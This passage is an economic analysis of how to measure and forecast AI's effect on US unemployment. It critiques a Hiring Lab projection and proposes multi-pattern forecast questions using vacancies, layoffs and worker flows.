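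Cecchetti and Schoenholtz use the same survey in their advice to a Federal Reserve task force that Warsh set up to study AI. One of the task force's leaders is the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). The surveyed economists expect 5% unemployment in 2030 under both slow and moderate AI progress, so Cecchetti and Schoenholtz conclude that the unemployment rate won't show which path the economy is on. They recommend watching worker flows, the share of work hours that AI assists, and prices and quantities measured together. They also want the Fed to name in advance the evidence that would change its mind and to report on it regularly.

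That last recommendation is the most valuable because it stops a forecaster from deciding after the fact that whatever happened was a sign of AI. The measure of AI-assisted hours is less helpful for diagnosis because it shows how widely people use AI, and heavy use is compatible with reallocation, a demand shortfall or full employment.

It may also take years to distinguish the scenarios. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed estimated that AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of work hours in late 2024. Economists in the survey expect 8% in 2030 if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid. If use grew at a constant rate from the middle of the 2024 range, it would reach about 4.7% in late 2026 on the slow path and 7.3% on the rapid one. That gap of 2.6 percentage points is smaller than the 4.1-point range of the 2024 estimate. Worker flows are a better guide because they bear directly on unemployment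 and are already available every month.

In May 2026 Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, projected that mismatch between workers and jobs would add 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points to US unemployment by 2040. In the worst case, in which AI mostly replaces workers, the rate rises from 4.3% to nearly 8%. Combined unemployment in information, finance, and professional and business services rises from 4% in 2025 to 12% in 2032, while construction, health care and government are short of staff.

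Hiring Lab's model follows workers and vacancies in ten sectors and makes it hard to move between them, so it treats the rise in unemployment as structural by assumption. The published description includes no way for unemployed analysts to put waiters out of work by spending less. Retail unemployment stays at 4% in 2032, which is hard to believe if one in eight workers in some of the best-paid industries has no job. Adding a spending channel would probably raise total unemployment and make part of it a demand shortfall. The model's parameters also come from 2024 and 2025 data, when hiring was unusually slow. If some of that slowness was temporary, the projection wrongly extends it for fifteen years.

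In this projection's scenario where AI replaces workers, employment drops by 8.8 million by 2032, but Hiring Lab attributes 73% of that to aging and lower immigration rather than AI. People who retire don't become unemployed, so the total drop is a poor guide to the rise in unemployment.

The projection can be tested well before 2040. It puts the 2032 labor force at about 153 million and employment at about 142 million, which already implies unemployment of roughly 7%. The labor force would have to shrink by an average of more than 800,000 a year to get there, and it shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026. Unemployment fell over that year. The early data therefore fit the projected decline in labor supply but don't yet show the mismatch, and they cover only one year of seven.

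### Writing forecast questions that separate the causes

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within five years, as Karger and colleagues report. If a forecasting site asks only whether unemployment will reach 10% by 2030, an ordinary financial crisis could push it there, as one did in 2009. People who expected AI to cause mass unemployment would then score well even though AI wasn't the cause.

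A better question asks for a probability for each of several patterns. For the fourth quarter of 2027 compared with the fourth quarter of 2026, the possible answers could be:

- The average unemployment rate rises by less than 0.5 points, or falls.
- It rises by 0.5 points or more, and the job openings rate falls by no more than 0.3 points.
- It rises by 0.5 points or more, the openings rate falls by more than 0.3 points, and the monthly layoff rate rises by at least 0.2 points.
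- It rises by 0.5 points or more and the openings rate falls by more than 0.3 points, but the layoff rate rises by less than 0.2 points.

The last three patterns roughly match reallocation, a demand shortfall and a hiring freeze. The 0.3-point threshold comes from the Beveridge curve. Starting from October 2026, if the curve didn't move, a half-point rise in unemployment would go with a fall of about 0.5 to 1.1 points in the openings rate. A smaller fall would mean the curve had shifted outward. A surge of job seekers could also produce the second pattern, so a companion question about the size of the labor force would help.

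The four-part question rewards forecasters for understanding what is happening in the labor market. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 40% chance that unemployment rises by half a percentage point. The first gives a 30% chance to the second pattern, in which unemployment rises while vacancies hold steady, and the other gives 30% to the third pattern. Each splits the remaining 10% evenly between the other two patterns with rising unemployment. If the second pattern occurs, the forecasters tie on a yes-or-no question about whether unemployment rises. On the four-part question, the first forecaster's Brier score, a sum of squared errors in which lower is better, is 0.86 and the other's is 1.36.

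A separate question on worker flows could be whether a lower job-finding rate will account for more than half of any rise in unemployment. The question has to specify the calculation, such as holding the separation rate at its starting value and recomputing the steady-state unemployment rate. If separations go from 1.2% to 1.25% and job finding from 28.8% to 26.5%, the steady-state rate rises from 4.0% to 4.5%. With separations held at 1.2%, the rate would have risen only to 4.33%, so lower job finding accounts for about two-thirds of the rise and the answer is yes. Three-month averages would keep one noisy month from deciding the result.

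Questions about economic data also need to specify a date for reading the answer, because revisions can change it. The Bureau's first estimate of job openings for October 2025 was above 7.5 million, but the revised estimate was not. For the questions above, the figures published on April 1, 2028 would be a sensible choice, because the yearly revisions should be out by then. A question meant to test predictions of market reactions should use the first estimate instead.

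The Karger survey's question about wealth referred to individuals in one place and households in another, an inconsistency the researchers acknowledge. The survey also told respondents who thought human economic activity might cease to enter 0% for the labor share, so a zero could mean either that the economy had ended or that all income went to capital. It would be better to ask for the probability that the economy ends as a separate question. The survey handled missing data well by arranging for a panel of experts to choose a substitute if nobody repeats the St. Louis study of AI-assisted hours.

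Forecasting questions about AI's role are the hardest to write because a result can change when researchers clean their data, as the payroll study's firm-adjusted estimate did. If a question resolves on that estimate, the outcome would depend partly on the next revision. A more reliable question would fix a published exposure score and a list of occupations in advance, then compare unemployment in those occupations with the rate elsewhere, using public survey data averaged over a year. The threshold should be set relative to how the two groups normally move in a slump. This comparison would measure a gap but not its cause, so the resolution criteria should refer to the gap and leave out AI.
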